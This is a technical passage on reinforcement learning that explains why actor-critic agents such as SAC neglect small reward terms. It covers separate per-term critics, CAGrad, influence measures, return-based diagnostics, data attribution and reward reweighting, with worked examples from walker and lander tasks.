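SAC counters overestimation by taking the lower of two value estimates. When the critic estimates a separate value for each reward term, an obvious extension is to take the lower estimate for each term separately. MacGlashan and colleagues call this version SAC-D-Naive, and it performed significantly worse than SAC.

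The trouble is that the two critics may disagree in opposite directions on different terms. Suppose one critic estimates 150 for the walker's progress and −20 for energy, a total of 130. The other estimates 146 and −14, a total of 132. The lower total is 130. The lower progress estimate and the lower energy estimate add up to only 126, which is below what either critic predicts. For weights that aren't negative,

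$$\sum_i w_i\min_j Q_i^{(j)}\;\le\;\min_j\sum_i w_iQ_i^{(j)}$$

The gap grows with the number of terms. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, SAC-D has ten outputs, including one for randomness. If each had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 after weighting, taking the lower total would reduce the estimate by 0.54 on average. Taking the lower estimate for each output would reduce it by 1.69, about three times as much. The ordinary minimum already tends to steer the agent away from actions with noisy estimates, and the larger reduction strengthens this effect.

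Choosing by the total makes sense because the actor maximises the total, so the selection effect arises there. It also keeps the outputs consistent with each other, since they all come from one critic. But it doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate of each term. In the walker example, the chosen critic has the higher of the two progress estimates. This could matter for a safety penalty, where a developer might want a cautious estimate of that term in particular.

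### When the outputs pull the network in different directions

The outputs share most of the critic's parameters, so an update that improves one prediction can make another worse. A term with large errors can also dominate the update. MacGlashan and colleagues used an existing method from multi-task learning, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), to limit this. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for output $i$, and $g_0$ the average of these gradients. Ordinary training steps against $g_0$. CAGrad steps against a nearby vector $d$, chosen to help the worst-off output as much as possible:

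$$\max_d\,\min_i\; g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

For a small step, $g_i\cdot d$ is proportional to the reduction in the loss for output $i$. The constant $c$, which was 0.5 in SAC-D, limits how far the step can be from the average.

For example, suppose a critic has two shared parameters and two outputs whose loss gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). The average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). A step against it improves the first output by 4 × 1.5 = 6 units but makes the second worse by 1. CAGrad instead chooses about (0.94, 1.06), which improves the first output by only 3.8 units but also improves the second by 0.1.

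Learning a separate value for each reward term could keep the critic from overwriting what it has learned about a small term while it learns a large one. But this affects only the critic's parameters. The actor still follows the weighted sum, so predicting a small term better doesn't make it count for more than its weight.

### Results in eight environments

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC with three versions of SAC-D in eight simulated control environments: SAC-D-Naive, SAC-D with the minimum of the total, and that same agent with CAGrad added. They ran ten trials per method and used SAC's published settings throughout. The environments already computed their rewards as sums, so separating the terms didn't change the tasks.

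Averaged over all environments, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, although its results varied more. In most environments, SAC-D performed about as well as SAC, with or without CAGrad. The largest gain was on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles and pits, and SAC-D with CAGrad did significantly better than SAC. Data collection and training ran on separate machines, so timing differences might have given the agents different experience. To rule this out, MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one training step per environment step, and SAC-D with CAGrad was still ahead after a million steps. They suggested that predicting several quantities may have helped the network learn useful features, but made no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

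Without CAGrad, SAC-D failed badly on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Even an untrained Ant rarely ends an episode by failing, so the replay buffer holds few final transitions. No rewards or penalties follow a final transition, so the correct value for each term drops to that term's reward on the last step. Critics trained on few of these transitions make very large errors on them, and the resulting gradients destabilised training.

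A single critic may have been affected less because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If it predicts 60 points of future progress and −50 of control cost, an unexpected ending leaves a combined error of only 10, whereas separate outputs would have errors of 60 and 50. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed the endings from the environment, both SAC and SAC-D improved, and the difference between them became much smaller.

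CAGrad largely repaired the performance on Ant by giving less weight to outputs with large losses. This stabilises learning, but it could also slow the learning of rare penalties, which are already at risk of neglect. A collision term, for example, also produces occasional large errors, and the transitions that produce them may be the only ones from which the critic can learn about collisions. The experiments don't test whether this happens.

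CAGrad is also slow, because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. A faster solver might reduce the difference.

The benchmark therefore suggests only that learning separate values doesn't have to reduce performance, given the right minimum and some protection against conflicting gradients. It compares total returns, so it provides little evidence about whether agents neglect small terms.

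### A different scale for each reward channel

Separate values also let an agent learn each one on a scale that suits it. Fatemi and Tavakoli combined their value mappings with a split of the reward into channels. A channel can be a reward term, or part of a single reward, as in their split by size. Each channel $j$ stores its values $\tilde Q^{(j)}$ after a mapping $f_j$, and the agent undoes the mappings to get the total:

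$$Q(s,a)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,f_j^{-1}\big(\tilde Q^{(j)}(s,a)\big)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the channel's weight. The agent finds the next action that maximises this total, and every channel uses that action in its target. As with Sarsa, no channel looks ahead for itself. Each target then goes through the two-stage averaging that van Seijen and colleagues introduced for logarithmic Q-learning. The mappings may differ between channels, but the discount factor and the two learning rates must be the same for all of them.

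A mapping can be as simple as multiplication by a constant. Suppose the walker's energy channel stores its values multiplied by 100, and the network fits the energy and progress channels with errors of about 0.5 on the stored scale. After the conversion back, the energy error is about 0.005, while the progress error is still about 0.5. The conversion also divides the stored energy gap between two actions by 100, which returns it to its original size, so the term keeps its intended weight. The mapping therefore changes how precisely the agent learns the term without changing the term's weight, which a mapping of the total couldn't do.

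Once the policy that maximises the total has settled, each channel's update evaluates that policy for the channel's own reward. If learning is accurate, the channel's value is then an ordinary term Q-value, which a developer can compare with the rewards the agent collects. Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that a channel's value has no meaning by itself, because the channel doesn't choose the actions used in its own target. Their warning is sound while the policy is still changing.

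Fatemi and Tavakoli ran their experiments on Atari games, which return a single score. We don't yet know how well different mappings work for a designer's own reward terms, or in an agent with a separate actor.

### Does a modern critic need separate values?

A direct comparison comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where one agent often learns to act under many weightings of its objectives. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) starts from CAPQL, an algorithm similar to SAC in which the actor and the critic both receive the weights as input. CAPQL's critic predicts a separate value for each objective. Since the actor uses only the weighted sum of these values, *Momba* replaces the separate predictions with a single prediction of the sum.

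They also changed the critic to output probabilities for 101 possible returns between −5 and 5 instead of a single number. The Q-value is the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities. They trained the critic with cross-entropy, a loss for comparing probability distributions, instead of squared error. The network is also larger, and it normalises its inputs, internal signals and parameters to keep training stable.

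The experiments covered seven continuous control tasks with ten random seeds each. They compared agents by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's policies match or surpass when trained or run under different reward weights. Momba's hypervolume was about 132% higher than CAPQL's. It was also about 35% higher than that of PGMORL, an earlier method that trains separate policies, although PGMORL used 12 to 120 times as many environment steps. Enlarging CAPQL's network without the other changes didn't help, but the new loss did. A plain network with the cross-entropy loss matched or beat the modern network with squared error.

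Štafa and colleagues tested whether predicting only the sum had hurt performance by building another version of Momba with a separate distribution for each objective. The outputs shared most of the network, and the agent chose between its two critics by their weighted totals, as SAC-D does. The two versions performed almost identically, so an agent that needs the individual values can have them with little loss in performance.

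The result also suggests that a cross-entropy loss could be another way to deal with SAC-D's failure on Ant. This loss bounds the gradients, so a few very wrong predictions can't dominate an update as they can with squared error. The version of Momba with separate outputs performed about as well as the single-output version across the seven tasks, one of which was a form of Ant, without using CAGrad. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks, networks and rewards differed from those of MacGlashan and colleagues.

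Momba also rescales each objective's reward by the largest return observed so far. If the largest returns were 3,000 for speed and 30 for energy, rescaling would make them equal, and a point of energy would count 100 times as much, relative to a point of speed, as it did before. This suits an agent that has to cover all possible weights, but a developer with fixed weights would have to undo the rescaling when adding up the terms.

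These tasks were not a hard test for small terms, because six had only two objectives, one had three, and the rewards were of roughly similar size. In the two-objective Walker2D, for instance, the squared torques have a weight of 1 rather than 0.001. Hypervolume also summarises a whole set of policies, so it can't show whether a particular weighting led the agent to neglect a term.

### What still reaches the actor

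A separate loss for each reward term helps most clearly in the earlier example, where a critic could omit $g$ from $10f+0.1g$ and barely increase its loss. If separate outputs predict $f$ and $g$, and each term has a variance of 1, omitting $g$ leaves half of the combined loss. The target for $g$ also excludes the noise in $f$, so the critic may need far fewer samples to learn $g$.

This requires the replay buffer to store the unweighted reward terms. In their benchmark, MacGlashan and colleagues used the terms as the environments provided them and set their own weights to 1 by default. The energy output for Walker2d therefore presumably had to predict a penalty that the environment had already multiplied by 0.001, and gained little of this advantage.

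Even with accurate scales, the actor follows the slope of the sum, and the errors add up along with the values. If $e_i$ is the error in term $i$'s estimate, the actor's direction is off by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_a e_i(s,a)$$

In the earlier example, two actions differed by 0.05 points of energy, and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 meant the critic ranked them correctly only 54% of the time. If a separate output predicted the energy cost perfectly but the progress output had that same error, the ranking would still be correct only 54% of the time. The agent would need a better estimate of progress to rank the actions more accurately, even though energy is the term it neglects.

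The same holds for the walker whose critic wrongly links small torques to falling. A separate energy output can correctly give the gentler gait a higher value, but the outputs for staying upright and moving forward will still predict a large loss, so the actor will still avoid small torques. However, a developer can now see which terms carry the false prediction and check it against what happens when the robot walks gently.

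## How can a developer find out which terms an agent neglects, and why?

A walking robot may waste energy because the critic misestimates the energy term or something else, or because the reward weights make the waste worthwhile. The easiest tests show only that the agent does badly on a reward term, and narrowing down the cause takes more demanding ones.

### Logging what each term earns

The developer runs the current policy with training switched off and records each reward term's total before and after weighting. The unweighted total measures the behaviour, such as squared torques that sum to 2.16 per step. The weighted total shows how much that behaviour reduces the agent's reward.

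Sometimes a term's small size is enough to explain why the agent neglects it. At the default energy weight of 0.001, the energy term subtracts about 0.002 points per step from the walker's reward, while the other terms together add about 2.5. A developer who sees this should reconsider the weight before looking for errors in the critic.

Otherwise, the developer needs something to compare the log with, because an energy use of 2.16 is wasteful only if the robot could walk as well with less. The comparison can come from other training runs with the same settings or from a hand-written controller. Suppose the energy weight is 0.1, and four runs end with a Q-value of about 228 while a fifth reaches 240 because its gait is gentler. The four runs have missed an improvement that the weights favour. The developer can't tell from the log whether critic error was the cause, since poor exploration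 would leave the same record.

### Comparing predictions with returns

If the critic has a separate output for each reward term, as in SAC-D, the developer can compare each prediction with what follows. At step $t$ of a test episode, the output $Q_i(s_t,a_t)$ should on average equal

$$G_{i,t}=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k R_i(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

An episode that stops at a time limit cuts this sum short. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than 500 steps ahead carry less than 1% of the total discounted weight, so the developer only needs to leave out the last 500 steps before the limit. If the critic has only one output, the developer can train separate outputs afterwards on the stored data, but these outputs show how predictable each term is, not what the original critic has learned about it.

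Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, measured a critic's error as the average of $|Q-G|/|G|$, using the total reward. A total can hide a missing term. With an energy weight of 0.1, a walker's critic that leaves out energy predicts 250 points instead of 228.4, an error of 9.5%. For the energy term alone the error is 100%. (Dividing by the return breaks down when a term earns nothing, like a collision penalty in an episode without collisions, and the plain difference is safer there.)

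MacGlashan and colleagues found two faults by inspecting predictions in Lunar Lander. One concerned the landing bonus. The agent had learned to land, and its predictions for most terms matched their returns well. But near the end of an episode all the predictions became constant, which was wrong for the landing term. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. The discounted value of a 100-point bonus is about 78 points when it is 25 steps away and rises with each step, but a critic with constant inputs can only make a constant prediction. Even the best constant would have a root-mean-square error of about 6.4 points over those steps.

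They gave the agent one more input, the time since the spacecraft had stopped moving. To measure the effect, they recorded 2,000 episodes from one policy and trained two new networks to predict the landing return, one with the extra input and one without it. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The extra input reduced the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.52 to 0.996. Without the extra input, the error was about as large as a constant guess would give.

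The other fault concerned the crash penalty. A crash can only cost points, so the term's Q-value can never be positive, but after the agent had learned to land, the critic's prediction wandered to both sides of zero. This was most pronounced when MacGlashan and colleagues cut the replay buffer from a million transitions to 20,000, presumably because few crashes were left in it. They capped the target at zero,

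$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

and added a loss for positive predictions. The predictions then stayed negative, but the policy didn't get any better. A false prediction is therefore not proof of neglect, because the error may not affect which action looks best.

A developer can check the sign or range of a prediction without running test episodes. If a term's weighted reward always lies between $l\le 0$ and $u\ge 0$, its weighted Q-value must lie between $l/(1-\gamma)$ and $u/(1-\gamma)$. For the walker's energy term with a weight of 0.1, that range is −60 to 0.

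All these comparisons test the critic on actions the actor already takes. A critic can predict the returns of those actions well and still be wrong about how the return would change with a different action, and the actor learns from the critic's estimate of that change.

### Measuring influence

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a measure of how strongly each reward term affects the choice of action, which they call influence. Ideally, one would find the best policy $\pi^*$ for the composite reward, find the best policy $\pi^*_{\neg i}$ for the same reward without term $i$, and see how far apart their actions are:

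$$\mathcal I_i^*(s)=\big\|\pi^*(s)-\pi^*_{\neg i}(s)\big\|$$

This would mean solving the task again for every term. The first approximation keeps the current policy's term Q-values. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest weighted sum of all of them, $Q^\pi$, and let $a^*_{\neg i}$ be the action with the highest sum when term $i$ is left out, $Q^\pi_{\neg i}=Q^\pi-w_iQ_i^\pi$. Influence then becomes the distance between these two actions:

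$$\mathcal I_i^\pi(s)=\big\|a^*-a^*_{\neg i}\big\|$$

Finding the best of infinitely many torques is still slow. The second approximation therefore replaces each maximisation with one gradient step of size $\lambda$, starting from the action $\bar a$ that the actor currently prefers. The starting point cancels:

$$\big\|(\bar a+\lambda\nabla_a Q^\pi)-(\bar a+\lambda\nabla_a Q^\pi_{\neg i})\big\|=\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q^\pi-\nabla_a Q^\pi_{\neg i}\big\|$$

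The two Q-functions differ only by $w_iQ_i^\pi$, so this reduces to

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\|\nabla_a Q_i^\pi(s,a)\big\|_{a=\bar a}$$

A term's influence is the length of its action gradient multiplied by the size of its weight and by a constant. Dividing that influence by the sum of all the terms' influences gives the term's share.

For example, suppose an action consists of two torques, and the weighted gradients of two terms are (3, 4) and (−0.3, 0.4). Their lengths are 5 and 0.5, so their shares are 91% and 9%. The actor follows the sum, (2.7, 4.4). Removing the second term would change the sum's direction by about 5 degrees.

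A term with a large Q-value can have almost no influence. If small changes in torque don't affect the walker's risk of falling, the gradient of the upright term is zero. The immediate energy gradient, at the default weight and torques of 0.6, has a length of about 0.003. The energy term then has more influence than the upright term, even though the energy term's Q-value is nearly 500 times smaller.

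Opposed terms can both have high influence while the actor hardly moves. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), each term has a 50% share and the sum is zero. Trained agents should often be close to this situation, because the weighted gradients must cancel when the actor is at a peak of the critic's total, away from the torque limits. With just two terms, the weighted gradients are then equal and opposite, so each share is 50% whatever the weights are (unless both gradients are zero). Equal shares late in training therefore don't mean that the terms matter equally. To see which way a term pulls, the developer can log the component of its gradient along the sum. In the first example, this is 4.98 for the larger term and 0.18 for the smaller.

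The approximations also limit what influence can measure. Because it is calculated with the current policy's values, it doesn't account for how future behaviour would change if the term were removed. A single gradient step also misses actions far from the current one, so a term that would favour a completely different gait may have little influence on the present gait.

Influence can still help explain particular decisions. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted it over one episode of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the task with obstacles and pits. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points. At one, the robot was close to falling into a pit, and the forward reward became dominant again once the robot had steadied itself. At the other, the robot could no longer advance and the penalty stayed dominant, which suggests that the robot preferred standing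 to falling. The agent may have needed more exploration if the obstacle was passable, but influence alone doesn't show whether it was.

Averaging a term's share over an episode would hide the brief moments when that share is large. If a collision term has a share of 90% in 2% of the steps and 1% in the others, its average share is under 3%, though the term may be working as intended.

Low influence is also ambiguous over a whole training run. In Lunar Lander, averaged over ten runs, the crash penalty began with high influence and then lost it, as expected once the agent learned to avoid crashing. Several other terms never had much influence, and MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that these might be unnecessary or might need more attention. In SAC, the shares also omit the actor's bonus for randomness in its current action, because that bonus doesn't pass through the critic.

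### Checking a change of action against measured returns

The main problem with influence is that it is computed from the critic's gradients, and the critic may be wrong. The energy term will have little influence if the critic has failed to learn it, but also if the critic is accurate and energy hardly matters. High influence can be misleading too. A tiny but steep error in value, like the earlier $0.01\sin(100a)$, would make a poorly learned term look highly influential. MacGlashan and colleagues themselves warn that value estimates "represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth".

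To test those gradients, a developer has to change the actions and measure what happens. Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi'$ a slightly altered one, for instance with every torque reduced by 5%. If both start from the same states, then for each reward term

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}[G_i]-\mathbb E_\pi[G_i]=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q_i^\pi(s_t,a'_t)-Q_i^\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

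where $a'_t$ is the altered action. Each bracket is the gain from altering one action and then going back to the old policy. Written out, it is the reward for that step, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. When the brackets are added up, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the new return minus the old.

The developer measures the left side in test episodes. For the right side, the developer runs the altered policy and uses the learned critic's estimates in place of the true Q-values. If the two sides clearly disagree, the critic is wrong about the change. This test doesn't require resetting the simulator to particular states, but it needs enough episodes to average out chance.

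The walker with an energy weight of 0.1 shows how this could work. The actor uses torques of 0.6. The altered policy uses torques of 0.4 and, in this example, is just as fast and stable, but the critic wrongly links small torques to falling. The predictions for uprightness and speed are made up, and all figures are weighted and discounted.

| Reward term | Change predicted by the critic | Measured change |
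|---|---|---|
| Upright | −20 | 0 |
| Speed | −10 | 0 |
| Energy | +12 | +12 |
| Total | −18 | +12 |

The critic predicts the energy term correctly, but the agent still neglects it because the critic's false predictions about the other two terms outweigh it. If the critic instead predicted a gain of 1 point for energy and no change for the other two, the energy estimate would be at fault. If the measured total were negative and the critic predicted it correctly, the agent would have good reason to keep its larger torques.

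In SAC, the old policy should sample its actions as it does in training, and the second Q-value in each bracket becomes an average over sampled actions. The altered policy should stay close to the old one, since the critic's errors in states far from those the old policy visits are a poor guide to the actor's next update. The developer has to choose which change to try, and a small one that clearly favours the suspect term is a sensible start.

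### Training again without a term

The test that takes the most compute is to retrain the agent with a term removed or its weight changed. Retraining captures everything that influence leaves out, including how the term affects exploration and later behaviour. If the robot walks the same way without its energy penalty, the penalty had little effect on training, but the test doesn't show whether it should have had more. Likewise, if retraining with ten times the weight changes the agent's behaviour, that doesn't prove the agent neglected the term before, because an agent that had traded it off correctly would also change.

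A test closer to the definition of neglect is to improve the critic while keeping the reward fixed. The developer freezes the actor, collects fresh data that include altered actions, and trains the critic until it accurately predicts how those alterations change the return. Then the actor resumes training. If it now does better on the term and the composite return rises, the old critic was limiting the actor.

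Either test needs several runs, since runs with identical settings can produce different behaviour. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small language model for answering a nonsense word with a particular made-up token. Three runs that differed only in random seed learned to do this on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Comparing a single run with a reward term to a single run without it could therefore easily mislead a developer.

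Reusing the training data makes the test less work. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with a table of Q-values instead of a network. They logged every update, then replayed the log in the same order, removing either the penalties for events such as collisions and leaving the road or the entire experiences that contained those penalties. For four of the six training stages, the results table gives the number of test starts, out of 40, from which the agent reached its goal.

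| Stage | Full log | Penalties removed | Whole experiences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 9 | 27 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 38 | 39 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In two of these stages, keeping the bad experiences without their penalties did more harm than deleting them, presumably because the agent could still learn from the points it earned on the way. In the stage with the parked vehicle, the penalties made no difference, but the agent may already have learned caution because each replay started from the Q-values of the stage before.

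The replay can also explain single decisions. In one case, the agent steered left and braked, which it preferred to driving straight on by 6.14 points. Most of this preference depended on one penalty in an earlier training episode, when the agent had driven straight and gone off the road. Removing that penalty reduced the preference to 0.48, and removing the whole experience that contained it reversed the preference to −1.49.

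A fixed log can't show how the agent would have explored without the penalties. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing data can mean two different things when a learner's actions affect the data it later collects. For the walker, a developer could delete the energy term from the stored rewards and retrain on the same buffer, or delete it and let the robot collect new experience. The first option needs no new simulation, but the buffer may lack gaits the robot would discover under the second. With a neural network, unlike a table, small differences in training can change the outcome, so even retraining on the same buffer needs several runs.

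*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests the effect of removing behaviours instead of rewards. It records a trained agent with several objectives, divides the episodes into 20-step segments and groups similar segments. It then trains imitators, each on data that leaves out one group, and measures how the return for every objective changes. This could show that a walker's long leaps raise its return for speed but lower its return for saving energy. But the imitators learn from the recorded behaviour and not from the agent's critic, so the method can't show whether the critic misjudged the leaps.

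### Tracing the error to stored experience

Once a critic's prediction has proved false, the developer will want to know which data led to it. Data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a model. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, applied it to PPO, a common algorithm that learns from fresh data in each round. PPO's updates depend on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For each recorded step, they estimated whether training on it would help or harm the agent's return, by comparing the gradient from that step with the gradient of a measure of overall improvement. (They also call this effect influence, but it belongs to a recorded step and not to a reward term.)

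The most harmful steps had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, some moves away from the goal had positive estimates and some moves towards it had negative ones. Hu and colleagues checked the estimates against averages of the returns the agent had actually earned. Many of the harmful steps had estimates with the wrong sign, and the errors were often large. Across six standard tasks, filtering out some of the harmful steps let the agent match ordinary PPO's best performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds.

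This supports the idea that bad value estimates cause bad learning, but it isn't evidence of reward-term neglect. The study used the total reward and on-policy data, and it compared estimates with measured returns only in FrozenLake. In tasks with large or continuous state spaces, checking every step would mean resetting the simulator to each state and running many episodes from it, which Hu and colleagues consider generally infeasible. In MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, they filtered steps using advantages estimated from the few repeated visits in the data, and this made learning worse. Their own method has a weakness similar to that of reward-term influence, because it measures improvement with the same advantage estimates that may be wrong. They found that this measure became unreliable in rounds where PPO was failing to improve.

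For off-policy agents, Hiraoka and colleagues estimated how each group of 5,000 stored transitions affects SAC's returns and its critic's accuracy. Deleting each group in turn and retraining would have taken about 462 days on the Humanoid task, while their method took about one day. It trains only a random half of the network's parameters on each group's data, then switches to the other half to approximate a network that never saw the group. The approximation is inexact because the halves assigned to different groups overlap.

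Older experience tended to make the critic less accurate, which fits the earlier evidence that agents overfit to their first data. In the two worst of ten Humanoid runs, removing the group of experiences that most harmed the critic reduced its relative error from about 30 to about 20 late in training. In the two worst Hopper runs, removing the group that most harmed the policy raised the return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best of many half-networks, regardless of which data each one wasn't trained on. A developer could apply the same method to the error in predicting a single reward term, though Hiraoka and colleagues measured the error only for the total reward.

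Attribution needs its own controls. Nautiyal knew which training examples had taught the language model its planted response, and so could test whether gradient-based methods found them. In two of three runs, ranking training steps by gradient size alone matched or beat the best targeted method. For single examples, the results changed between runs and even between fresh samples from the same model. A developer who traces a walker's avoidance of small torques to a set of early falls should check that these transitions don't stand out merely because their gradients are large, and that deleting them changes the prediction.

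### Causes that look like critic error

Missing information can cause the same false predictions as poor training. With the landing bonus, for example, more training could not have helped the critic distinguish moments with identical observations. To test for this, a developer can train a separate predictor on measured returns, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, first without the suspected missing input and then with it. If the predictor succeeds only with the input, the agent needs better observations rather than a different loss or weight.

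Poor exploration can cause critic error, because a critic is often wrong about actions the agent has never tried. The developer can count how many transitions in the replay buffer have small torques and a stable gait. If there are hardly any, the developer can collect some with the altered policy from the earlier check. If the critic's predictions become accurate after training on these transitions, the error probably came from missing experience, but if they stay wrong, the network, its loss or its inputs are more likely causes. Accurate predictions don't rule out poor exploration, since an agent can settle into a mediocre gait even with an exact critic.

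In SAC, the temperature can imitate neglect even when the critic is perfect. For given Q-values, SAC's ideal actor chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. With two actions that differ by $\Delta$ in Q-value, it picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\alpha}}$$

At a temperature of 0.2, the agent picks the better of two actions only 56% of the time if their values differ by 0.05, but 99% of the time if they differ by 1.0 because one action makes more progress. The earlier critic, with a random error of 0.5, ranked the actions correctly 54% of the time for the small gap and 98% for the large one. It would therefore be nearly impossible to tell from the agent's choices alone whether the temperature or the critic's error caused the neglect.

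The same happens with continuous torques. Suppose that in some state, one joint's torque $a$ affects only the energy term, which has a weight of 0.1 and contributes $-0.1a^2$ to the Q-value. At a temperature of 0.2, the ideal actor draws the torque from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, truncated at −1 and 1. The squared torque then averages 0.29, compared with 0.33 for a uniformly random torque. The energy term has almost no visible effect, even though the actor's most likely torque is zero, which is optimal.

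The developer can first test the agent by always taking its most likely action instead of sampling one at random. In this example, that would immediately eliminate the wasted energy. If most of the waste remains, randomness at test time isn't the main cause, but the temperature may still have shaped the policy, because SAC trains its actor to do well under its own randomness. The developer can then continue training at a lower temperature, or with a lower entropy target if SAC tunes the temperature automatically. At a temperature of 0.02 instead of 0.2, an ideal actor would choose the better of the two actions 92% of the time. If the real agent's choices hardly improve, the critic is again the most likely cause.

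## Can changing the weights bring a neglected term back?

A reward weight that suits one learning algorithm may not suit another, which complicates the obvious response to a neglected term, raising its weight. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *FastTD3* when they trained simulated humanoid robots to walk. FastTD3 is a version of TD3 that collects experience from many simulated robots at once and trains on batches of 32,768 transitions.

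With a reward whose weights suited PPO, PPO taught the G1 humanoid a natural walk, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Strengthening the penalty terms led FastTD3 to learn a smooth gait. When PPO was trained on the retuned reward, however, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

Seo and colleagues hypothesised that developers usually tune rewards for PPO and that other algorithms may need different ones. They didn't test whether critic error caused the arm movements. FastTD3's critic may have underestimated the penalties, but FastTD3 may also have optimised the reward better than PPO did. If the original penalties were too weak, flailing reduced the reward only slightly, and PPO may never have found that gait. Scoring both gaits with the original reward would help to separate the two explanations. If the calm gait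 scores higher, FastTD3 missed an improvement; otherwise, the problem was in the weights.

Even with perfect critics, learners with different discount factors can make different trade-offs under the same weights. In a December 2025 follow-up, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.97$ worked well for walking and $\gamma = 0.99$ for imitating human motion. The penalty for a fall 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 5% at $\gamma = 0.97$. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the penalty would need nearly eight times the weight to count as much against an immediate gain.

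The follow-up also weakens the idea that every algorithm needs its own reward. Its walking reward has fewer than ten terms, compared with the usual 20 or more, and is meant to be nearly identical for PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC, the matching version of SAC. The terms reward following a commanded speed, lifting the feet and staying up, and penalize faults such as poor posture and abrupt changes of action. All the penalties start small and grow as episodes get longer. FastTD3 and FastSAC learned to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies worked on real robots. However, the learning curves show only how well the robots followed the commanded speed, not whether the three algorithms responded equally to the penalties.

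### What a larger weight changes

In an earlier example, a critic with an error of 0.5 ranked two actions correctly only 54% of the time because they differed by 0.05 points of energy. Multiplying the energy weight by ten widens the gap to 0.5 points. If the error comes from the critic's estimate of progress, it stays at 0.5, and the critic now ranks the actions correctly 84% of the time. If the error comes from the estimate of energy, it also grows tenfold, and the critic is still right only 54% of the time. A larger weight can therefore help when the error comes from the estimates of other terms, but not when it comes from the estimate of the neglected term itself.

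A larger weight also makes a term harder for a single critic to leave out. In the earlier target of $10f+0.1g$, if the weight on $g$ is made ten times larger, a critic that omits $g$ leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained instead of 0.01%.

The weight can't make up for missing experience, though. If the replay buffer contains no collisions, raising the collision penalty has no effect on training. (Giving more weight to particular stored transitions is a different remedy.)

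A new weight can also change which policy is best. In the walker example with an energy weight of 0.1, the critic wrongly links small torques to falling. It predicts that reducing the torques from 0.6 to 0.4 would gain 12 points for energy but lose 30 for uprightness and speed. Raising the weight to 0.3 triples the predicted gain to 36 points, which exceeds the predicted loss. The actor then reduces its torques, the robot stays upright, and the new data correct the critic.

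Suppose the developer leaves the weight at 0.3, and the robot can reduce its torques further, from 0.4 to 0.3, by slowing from 1.5 to 1.4 metres per second. This lowers the sum of the squared torques by 0.42, so the robot gains 0.126 points per step and loses only 0.1 for the lower speed. It therefore slows down. At the original weight of 0.1, the gain would be only 0.042 points, so slowing down would reduce the total reward. If the developer instead returns the weight to 0.1 once the critic has learned from the gentle steps, a robot that follows the corrected estimates will keep its torques at 0.4 and its speed at 1.5 metres per second.

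Temporary reweighting changes the agent's experience during training but keeps the final objective. Permanent reweighting replaces the objective, which is right if the old weight didn't express what the designer wanted. If the old weight was right and the critic was wrong, a permanent increase compensates for the critic's error by changing the trade-off the agent is trained to make. After a temporary increase, the old gait may return when the weight falls if the false prediction comes from the critic's network or inputs rather than from missing experience. In either case, the developer should compare the policies from before and after reweighting by their return under the original weights.

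Changing a weight during training also changes the critic's targets. At torques of 0.6, the energy part of the walker's Q-value is −21.6 with a weight of 0.1 and −64.8 with a weight of 0.3. A single critic has to learn the new values, and the replay buffer must store the terms separately so that the algorithm can recompute old rewards. A critic with a separate output for each unweighted term avoids this jump.

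### The walker that stood still

MacGlashan and colleagues used a temporary weight on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the task with obstacles and pits. Early in training the robot moves almost at random, so it is far more likely to fall than to walk forward. It therefore learns about the penalty for falling long before it learns how to earn the forward reward, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stand still.

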